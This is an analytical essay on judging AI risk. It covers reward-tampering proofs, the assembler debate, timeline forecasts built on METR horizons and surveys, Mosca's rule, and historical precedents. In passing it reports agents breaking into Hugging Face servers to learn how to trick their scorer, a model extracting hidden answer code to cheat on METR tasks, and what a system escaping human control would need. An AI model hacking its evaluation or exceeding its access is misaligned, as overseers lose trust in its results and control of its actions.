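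Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved in 2011 that several kinds of agents of this type would take control of the signals they receive and stop doing what the reward was meant to encourage, like the laboratory rats of the 1950s that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits even when it meant not eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent rewarded by human users would try to replace them with a mechanism that gave rewards more reliably. But Bill Hibbard found that an agent can avoid the rats' behaviour if it knows something about its environment beforehand and pursues goals defined by its own model of the world instead of a reward signal.

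Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they are stretching Drexler's idea. Drexler wanted to show that a certain machine would work if someone built it. The AIXI proofs show how a certain kind of agent would behave, but not whether anyone could build a powerful one or whether today's language models are similar enough for the results to apply. The July attack on Hugging Face gives the theory some support, because agents broke into servers largely to learn how to trick the program that scored them, which is close to what Dewey described. But this is only one resemblance, and the agents were language models rather than anything like AIXI.

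### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Drexler's main subject was the molecular assembler, a machine that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exact positions while they bonded. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined assemblers that could make almost anything, including more assemblers, and warned that self-copying ones could threaten life on Earth. As with advanced AI, people were arguing about enormous benefits and dangers from a machine that didn't exist.

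Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought that assemblers were physically impossible. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters in which he and Eric Drexler argued about it. Smalley had objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit, and they would be too sticky to let go of what they held.

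Drexler answered that assemblers needed no such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to put the whole molecule in the right place. Enzymes and ribosomes, the parts of a living cell that speed up reactions and build proteins, also work without fingers.

Smalley objected that the enzymes and ribosomes in Drexler's comparison work in water, so they can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together instead of letting them drift in a liquid. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

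Drexler and Smalley each claimed more than their arguments supported. Drexler's example of ribosomes proves that one molecular machine can build others in water from a limited set of ingredients, but not that a machine working without water could build a computer. Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea couldn't work. The missing strategy was a good reason to doubt that anyone could build an assembler soon, but it didn't show a conflict with any law of nature. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Even if that was true, it didn't mean that anyone had a method for building it.

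Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann, on the opposite side, had asked for one too. The closest equivalent came from a committee of the US National Research Council, which Congress had asked to assess molecular self-assembly, a simpler process in which parts arrange themselves without being put in place. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found the process feasible, because manufacturers already used it, and then considered the more ambitious machines.

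The committee accepted that the arguments for these machines used established science, but found that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. Researchers could model the parts on a computer, but the tools to make them didn't exist, and proving that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". Researchers could also calculate the machines' speed, error rate and efficiency, but the committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what real machines would achieve, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments.

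The National Research Council compared this work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rockets for space travel, and with studies of space elevators made from hypothetical materials. Rockets later reached space, but nobody has built a space elevator. Both proposals rested on respectable calculations, so a funder can't tell from calculations alone whether a new proposal is more like the rocket or the space elevator.

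On the six questions, assemblers broke no known physical law but had only a partial existence proof. Drexler could sketch a route that began with using self-assembly to make simple molecular machines in liquid. Those machines would give some control over where molecules go, which would then be used to build machines with more control. Most of the later steps lacked a method, and almost nobody was paid to find one. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, written in early 2007, reports that the US government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology and that none of its research money had gone to nanomachines.

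The question about narrower systems had the most practical answer, because companies were already putting tiny manufactured particles in cosmetics and clothing, and hardly anyone had studied whether these were toxic. A regulator could justify safety tests on the particles whether or not they believed assemblers were possible. Twenty years after the committee's verdict, nobody has built the kind of assembler Drexler described.

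### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar uses the idea of a "technological horizon" to judge when thinking ahead about AI is likely to be useful. Futures fall within this horizon if people can understand them reasonably well from what they know now about AI and the society that will use it. For these futures, he recommends imagining a plausible extension of a current system, placing it in today's institutions, and looking for particular hazards and opportunities. He doesn't try to forecast how everything will turn out. For example, he expects AI agents to push towards further concentration of power because they will enter an economy in which a few large platform companies already have a great deal of it. Other forces, including better design, could push the other way.

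Lazar names four conditions that make it especially worthwhile to anticipate a technology's effects:

- The technology is progressing rapidly.
- The time between a research discovery and its use across society could be short.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- There are levers, meaning ways for people to influence the outcome beforehand.

He thinks AI meets all four, but concedes that the second is contentious because new technologies usually take years to spread. He answers that AI can reach people through software they already have. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, a new method of predicting which links people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months of being presented at a scientific conference. As for levers, the people who design an AI agent can change how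 it behaves, whereas ethicists have little say in how cloning works.

Transformative AI is the harder case. Lazar defines it as AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every part of society and has unprecedented abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. Whether it lies inside the horizon depends on whether it will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives.

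Lazar answers yes to both. He sees a real chance that transformative AI will arrive within a decade. If it does, he expects its basic design to resemble that of current systems, much as the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 resembles the older GPT-2. He also expects large institutions to stay fairly stable over that period. Today's leading companies would probably build the system, so people could influence it now. He says that someone who answers no to his questions should conclude that ethical work on transformative AI is neither feasible nor urgent.

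Both of Lazar's answers depend on transformative AI arriving early. If it takes forty years, both its design and the world around it may be unfamiliar. A similar design is also weaker evidence than he suggests, because R1 can solve mathematics problems that were far beyond GPT-2, despite their similar designs. Even if we know how a future system is built, its most important abilities may be hard to guess. Using the horizon to judge whether people can usefully prepare for a system also means assuming that the system will exist, so the horizon can't replace the questions about whether anyone could build it.

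### Claim C and the human brain

Nothing in known physics or mathematics rules out an AI system more capable than people. The best-known attempt to prove that such a system is impossible uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and so can do something no machine could. But the theorem applies only to consistent rules, and nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent. Even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't matter for claim C, because a machine could evade its owners without this ability.

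The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. If it works by ordinary physical processes, it proves that a physical object can think as well as a person. But it doesn't prove that computer chips can do the same at a reasonable cost. It also doesn't give engineers a method to follow, since they can't repeat hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

Above all, it proves that human-level ability is possible and not much more. Claim C requires a system that surpasses people, so its advocates need further arguments. One is that the brain's limits look like accidents of biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can switch billions of times. Another is that people could run many copies of a human-level program at once, and a thousand people can together do things that none could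 do alone. These are reasonable arguments, but neither shows how much ability the extra speed or numbers would add. Large organisations waste much effort on coordination, and a faster thinker still has to wait for experiments to finish.

Coups are another partial existence proof. Small groups of people have seized control of whole countries, so taking power doesn't require superhuman intelligence. But they needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and their opponents often removed them later. Coups therefore support the idea that a capable minority can take control, but give much less support to the most important part of claim C, that nobody could take it back.

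### Whether today's methods lead there

AI developers can describe a method for building the system. They train larger models with more computing power, reward them for completing tasks, and give them tools and memory. Unlike the designers of an assembler, they don't have to understand every part of the finished machine, because training produces the parts. This makes the method much easier to carry out, but it also means nobody can prove in advance which abilities training will produce.

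In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He doesn't rule out such intelligence in a machine, but he favours systems that learn how the physical world works by predicting what will happen in it. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world.

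He has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong because they write text one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of introducing a mistake that can't be repaired, an answer of n pieces is right with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. With e at 0.1% and n at 5,000, that probability is about 0.7%. But if the system finds and repairs 99% of its mistakes, e falls to 0.001% and the probability of a correct answer rises to about 95%.

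So the argument depends on whether the system can repair its mistakes. The National Research Council's committee had found the same thing about molecules. Simple self-assembly fails as the number of parts grows, and factories and living cells avoid this problem by correcting errors. Lazar thinks a similar change has happened in AI. Older language models used the same amount of computation for every piece of text and couldn't go back, which made a built-in limit plausible. Reasoning models can return to an earlier step and try something else.

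Results from 2026 count against the claim that mistakes must ruin long chains of reasoning. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. These scores have little bearing on LeCun's other premise, that text is a poor source for learning how the physical world works.

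Another test, ARC-AGI-3, bears on the suspicion that language models can only repeat patterns from their training. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). People can solve all the environments, so AI still trailed them, and a game on a screen is far simpler than a company or an army. Even so, the later score makes it hard to maintain that these systems can't deal with anything new. LeCun may still be right about models trained only to predict text, since developers now also train their models extensively by trial and error.

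Some versions of claim C depend on AI systems designing better AI systems, which design still better ones, until people can't keep up. Other sceptics reply that each improvement will be harder to find than the last. In a simple model, the first round of improvement adds a gain g, and every later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain can never exceed g/(1 − r). With r at 0.5, even endless rounds add only twice the first gain. If r is 1 or more, the model has no ceiling, though chip shortages and the time needed for experiments would still slow progress.

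The evidence so far concerns whether AI can do the research, and it gives almost no information about r. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that in mid-2026 agents were better at carrying out research than at judging what it showed. Claim C doesn't require runaway self-improvement, because human researchers can keep improving the systems.

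Some steps still lack a proven method. A system that escaped control would have to follow a plan for months, retain what it learned from experience, and succeed against people trying to stop it. Researchers have barely tested whether a system could overcome such opposition, and no responsible developer would run that test at full scale.

Many people are paid to work on the rest. Transformer notes that AI companies are racing to build AGI and that the prospect of it justifies their huge valuations. None of them wants a system that escapes control, but customers will pay for agents that plan far ahead, work without supervision and find weaknesses in software, which are most of the abilities such a system would need. Assemblers never had comparable commercial support.

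Unlike claims A and B, claim C needs a system that nobody has built. Transformer goes too far in placing loss of control among the risks that depend on AGI, because a system need not be an AGI to surpass people at evading oversight. But it would have to be much better at this than July's agents, which OpenAI found and contained.

In Betz's terms, human-level ability in a physical system has been shown to be possible, while the possibility of a system that people could never bring back under control has merely been stated. The case that such a system could be built is stronger than the case for assemblers was in 2006, because developers have a procedure that keeps producing new abilities and the money to continue with it. It is still weaker than the case for the planned bridge, because engineers can show before they start building that the road will reach the other side.

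## Estimating when it could arrive, and whether safety work can wait

Claim C depends on a system that nobody has built, though developers have a method that might produce one. To decide whether safety work can wait, a funder needs to estimate when the system could arrive and compare that with the lead time, which is the time needed to develop a safety measure and put it into use. Suppose the measure takes five years. If the system is thirty years away, the funder can spend the money elsewhere for now, but if it is three years away, the measure will be two years late even if work starts today.

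Forecasters mostly extend a trend, count the years of failure so far, or collect expert opinions. Their dates currently range from 2027 to beyond 2050, partly because they are forecasting different systems.

### Extending a trend

The trend that forecasters cite most comes from METR, which times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

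A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

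*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) also lowered their own estimate of the doubling time, to between 4 and 4.5 months.

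Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and the question is when one will reach a working month. A month is about 167 hours (40 hours a week for 50 weeks, divided by 12). The number of doublings needed is

log<sub>2</sub>(167 / 16) = 3.4

which takes about 14 months at four months each, or 24 months at seven. METR's measurements reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026, so a month-long horizon would arrive between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2028.

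The calculation starts at 16 hours and goes up from there because METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. The tasks in its original set took people 16 hours at most.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in tasks that a computer can mark may not carry over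 to work whose quality takes an expert, or several years, to assess.

The horizon figures are also less precise than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace, so this error affects the forecast less than the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time.

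Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, but difficulty climbs steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated partly from the years when models moved through the easier range could overstate the speed of later progress.

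Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat.

Most of these problems would move the date by months, but the gap between test tasks and real work could move it by years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with data that AI companies have released about their own research. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a task length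 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours, a working month, takes 9.3 doublings. Agents would therefore reach 80% success on month-long tasks in about three years if the task length doubles every four months, and in more than five years if it doubles every seven. Naam thinks even these estimates are optimistic, because the real-work figure has been growing more slowly than the benchmark figure. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

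The pace may also be changing. In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double every two months instead of every four, and the working month would be seven months away instead of 14. But outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. The estimate also relies on an index of easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement.

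Even a perfect forecast of the horizon wouldn't give a date for claim C. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. The same is true of evading human control, where a single failure might give the system away. On the kind of curve METR fits, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours would have a 99% horizon of under four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and the curve may not hold so far from the data. The estimate still gives a rough idea of how unreliable a system can be when it succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time.

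### Counting the years without success

Another approach is to estimate only from how long people have tried to build it, without considering what AI can do. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every possible success rate was equally likely.

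Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* dates the field of AI from a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956. Treat each of the 70 years since then as a failed attempt at AGI. The chance of failing again in the next year is 71/72, in the year after that 72/73, and so on up to 80/81 in the tenth year. When these ten fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels:

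71/72 × 72/73 × ... × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

The rule is less reasonable when applied to 1956. With no trials yet, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. People could have known at the time that this was too high, since difficult technologies rarely arrive in the first year of trying.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to fix this by replacing Laplace's rule with a family of rules that have four inputs: the chance of success in the first trial, a number that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, the date when serious attempts began, and what counts as a trial. He chose the inputs by common sense and by looking at other ambitious technologies. A trial can be a year, or it can be a certain amount of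 research or computing, which gives recent years more weight.

The estimate depends heavily on the chance of success assigned to the first trial. If that chance is f, and the other settings stay as in Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(1/f + n). Laplace's rule sets f at 1/2. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 falls from 12% to 2.6% (10/379).

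Davidson's overall estimate was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% (*Report on semi-informative priors*, 2021). He defined AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because Davidson designed his method for people who know little about how close researchers are to AGI, and someone deciding in 2026 knows much more than he could have in 2021. It is still a useful check on enthusiasm. Anyone who gives a far higher figure should be able to say which evidence moved them away from the base rate, and the trends above are the obvious candidates.

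### Asking forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

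People often quote the 2050 date without the 80%. Together they give a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

As of late July 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast the arrival of the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, and their median date was October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, do well on sets of exam and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car. These criteria include some robotics, which the panel's definition leaves out, but the system doesn't have to be able to do every office job.

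The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. AI reaches this level roughly when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than compete without any AI against automated researchers. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

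The definitions explain part of the difference, because an AI company might automate its own research long before anyone automates accountancy and law. But AI that can do all white-collar work is close to what the panel calls AGI, and the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of that by 2039, so there is also a real disagreement about timing.

It is hard to say whether the group or the panel has the stronger case. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic, the one with the missing evidence, did more than anything else to change the group's minds. But the panel filled in its survey before the July attack and METR's report, and its short-term forecasts already looked slow. Its median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with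 80% success in 2030. In May 2026, the longest horizon at that success rate was 3 hours 6 minutes, so eight hours was only 1.4 doublings away, or six to ten months on METR's trend. Either the experts expected the trend to slow sharply, or they didn't work out what it implied.

None of these definitions matches claim C. Claim C doesn't require AGI, and a system that could do every office job might remain manageable. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the date for claim C directly, so these forecasts are the best available substitute.

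### What cryptographers did about a machine that didn't exist

Cryptographers faced a similar problem with quantum computers. Much internet encryption relies on calculations that would take an ordinary computer far too long but that a large enough quantum computer could do quickly. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations had to replace this encryption before anyone built such a machine, and sooner still if their data had to stay secret for a long time.

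The rule named after the mathematician Michele Mosca needs only three numbers. As Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* explains it, X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. An organisation is in trouble if

X + Y > Z

The sum includes X because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. For example, a hospital in 2015 might have had to protect its records for 20 years and needed 8 years to change its systems, so X + Y was 28. TechCentral.ie's *Why quantum computing has the cybersecurity world white-knuckled* (2016) reports that Mosca put the chance of a break at one in seven by 2026 and 50% by 2031. If we use the 2031 date, Z was 16 years, and the hospital was already 12 years late even though the machine probably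 wouldn't exist for more than a decade. A shop that had to keep orders secret for one year and needed three years to change its systems would have had 12 years to spare.

*Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015) compares the situation to news that somebody will soon invent a universal lock pick, and points out that most people wouldn't wait for the first break-in before changing their locks.

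Governments broadly accepted this. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements, and in August 2024 it published its first three standards for encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand quantum attack, although no machine at the time could break the old methods. RSIS (2023), a Singaporean school of international studies, described the next stage as years of work in which engineers find and remove every use of the vulnerable methods. A draft NIST plan from late 2024 would forbid those methods after 2035. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told large organisations to find what they need to replace by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031, and finish by 2035.

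The process spans 19 years from NIST's first request to the final deadlines, even though most experts agreed that the safety measure was needed. This is evidence against assuming that institutions can prepare for a new technology in a year or two.

The comparison with AI is limited because cryptographers knew more about the threat and could test their defences. They knew exactly what a quantum computer would do, because the mathematician Peter Shor had published the method in 1994. They could also attack the proposed replacements without waiting for the machine. This proved essential in 2022, when researchers used an ordinary computer to break one promising candidate, SIKE, in about an hour, before anyone had made it a standard. People working on claim C can't test their measures against the system they worry about, and they know much less about what it would do. They can use Mosca's rule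 to work out when they need to start, but not whether their work will succeed.

### Applying the rule to AI

For most AI safety measures, X is close to zero, because a future system can't harm people today. There are exceptions, such as publishing a model's weights, which the developer can't recall later. When X is close to zero, safety work can wait only if the lead time Y is no longer than the wait Z. Nobody knows Z, so the useful quantity to estimate is the chance that the system arrives before the measure is ready.

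A simple model makes this easy to calculate. Assume that the chance of arrival is the same every year, given that the system hasn't arrived yet. If the median wait is m years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every m years. After a lead time of five years, the chance that it has arrived is therefore

1 − 2<sup>−5/m</sup>

In late 2026 the Metaculus date was about six years away, and setting m to 6 gives 44%. The panel's median of 2050 was 24 years away, which gives 13%. The panel gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving this century, and multiplying by 0.8 lowers its figure to about 11%. AI Futures' forecast implies a median about a year away.

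The lead time matters as much as the forecast:

| Median wait | 1-year lead time | 5-year lead time | 10-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| 6 years | 11% | 44% | 69% |
| 24 years, after the panel's 80% | 2% | 11% | 20% |

These percentages are illustrative, because the rows refer to different systems, none of them the one in claim C, and both the five-year lead time and the constant yearly chance are assumptions. With a median of 24 years, the model gives a 31% chance of arrival by 2039, whereas the panel said 25%, both before multiplying by 80%. The panel therefore thinks arrival in the early years is less likely than the model implies, and its real five-year figure is probably below 11%. A constant yearly chance could also be a poor fit for the shorter forecasts if AI research is speeding itself up.

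Even so, the table helps with some decisions. A company that can install a filter in a few weeks has little reason to do so years before the model exists. A research programme that needs ten years has a one-in-five chance of finishing too late even if the panel's slow forecast is right. People who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive can still agree that delaying such work is risky. Whether to accept that risk is a separate calculation, which depends on how severe the harm would be and how much the work would reduce it.

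Lead times can also change. More researchers may shorten them, and AI may help with safety research as it does with other research. OpenAI reports that the documented working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, with much of the growth after the July attack. But some steps are hard to speed up. Legislatures need time to pass laws even with better software, and a new inspectorate needs people who know how to inspect. Some research also becomes easier later, when researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous one, which is the best argument for delaying it.

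### Are these probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think governments shouldn't base policy on numbers like these. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because they have records of millions of them. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand orbits and can count craters. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have neither a record of similar events nor a tested theory behind them, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard them as guesses expressed as numbers. A forecaster's good record on elections or wars doesn't help much, because nobody knows whether that skill carries over to predicting extinction.

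They criticized forecasts of the probability of extinction, which is harder to estimate than a date of arrival. Forecasters can check their predictions about time horizons every few months. Still, much of the criticism also applies to the table. Its inputs range from 1 to 24 years, and its answers for a five-year lead time range from 11% to 97%, so a regulator could find a forecast to support nearly any policy.

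The usual reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A government that puts off a ten-year programme is betting that the system is more than ten years away, or that the programme wouldn't help, whether or not it writes down the odds. This is right, but it doesn't justify trusting a particular figure. It supports using a range and checking whether the decision changes within it. If a measure looks sensible at both 11% and 97%, the unreliability of the forecasts matters little. If it looks sensible only at 97%, as some severe restrictions might, Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against relying on that figure.

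A second objection concerns what happens after the invention. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI's effects depend on how fast people adopt it, and that adoption usually takes decades. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and work around them. Hospitals, banks and power companies have good reasons to be slow to adopt a technology that makes unpredictable mistakes, and regulators often require them to be. If so, an arrival in 2027 wouldn't transform the world by 2028, and there would be time to learn from smaller failures.

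This argument is persuasive for many harms, but less so for those that begin inside an AI company, where adoption has been fast. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing, so no customer had to adopt them first. Slow diffusion would still delay the later steps in claim C. A system can't take over a power grid through software that the grid's operators haven't installed, though it might break in.

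Kapoor was unsurprised when METR found in November 2026 that models did badly at open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed. METR's results and Naam's figures both fit his and Narayanan's view that benchmarks are weak evidence about real work. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic fits that view less well.

Past forecasts don't consistently support either side. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked it after a year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data,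 they raised this to 75%.

Other forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and a model came within 20 minutes of that before the survey closed. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that its members inferred from METR's report in November. According to the newsletter writer Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

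One group's forecasts were too fast in 2025 and too slow in 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows its leading members moving their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Forecasters are right to change their minds when the evidence changes, but a funder who rewrote a ten-year research plan after each update would have reversed course twice in two years.

Plans that don't depend on one date are better. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns against plans that would take too long if one arrived then, and against plans with no fallback if nothing decisive happens that year. A ministry that schedules its first meeting on the subject for 2030 could be too late, and a laboratory that spends its whole budget on an emergency in 2027 would have no money left if the emergency didn't come.

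## Using past technologies as precedents

Forecasts give a wide range of dates, so people deciding whether to invest in AI safety often turn to history. Advocates of early investment cite the atomic bomb, and sceptics cite scares that proved unfounded. Both sides can find plenty of examples, so it matters how someone chose a case and what they are using it to show.

### What a precedent can supply

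A past case may offer a base rate, a mechanism of harm, or evidence that early safety work helped. A case that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for the others.

A base rate is the share of similar cases in which the harm happened. Estimating it requires many cases counted in the same way, so a single dramatic accident gives almost no information about how often such accidents occur. A mechanism is the way the harm came about. One case is enough to establish it, provided the new technology has the same relevant parts. Evidence that early work helped is the hardest to get, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For example, the replacement of internet encryption shows how long preparation takes, but nobody has yet built the quantum computer that would test whether the preparation worked.

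Four steps guard against picking cases to suit a conclusion:

1. Choose the comparison class, meaning the group of cases that count as similar, before looking at how they turned out.
2. Include false alarms as well as warnings that proved right.
3. List the differences that would change the chance of harm, its size, or people's ability to recover.
4. State what would change if the case were dropped.

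The result depends mostly on the first step, choosing which class of past cases to use. Suppose a funder wants a precedent for claim C, that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. If the class is "general-purpose technologies", such as electricity, it contains no permanent loss of control. If the class is "encounters with a more capable rival", it includes the peoples whom European empires conquered and the apes whose survival now depends on human decisions. Neither class is absurd, but they support nearly opposite conclusions. A funder who sees the outcomes before choosing a class can pick the one whose outcomes they like. It is better to name the feature that is supposed to cause the harm, collect the cases that have it, and only then look up the outcomes. If two classes still seem defensible, the funder can try both and see whether the decision changes.

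The last step shows how much a funder's decision depends on a case. If the funder would make the same decision without it, the case is only an illustration, and there is little point in arguing about it. If the decision would change, the case needs much closer scrutiny than famous stories usually get.

### Atomic power and "moonshine"

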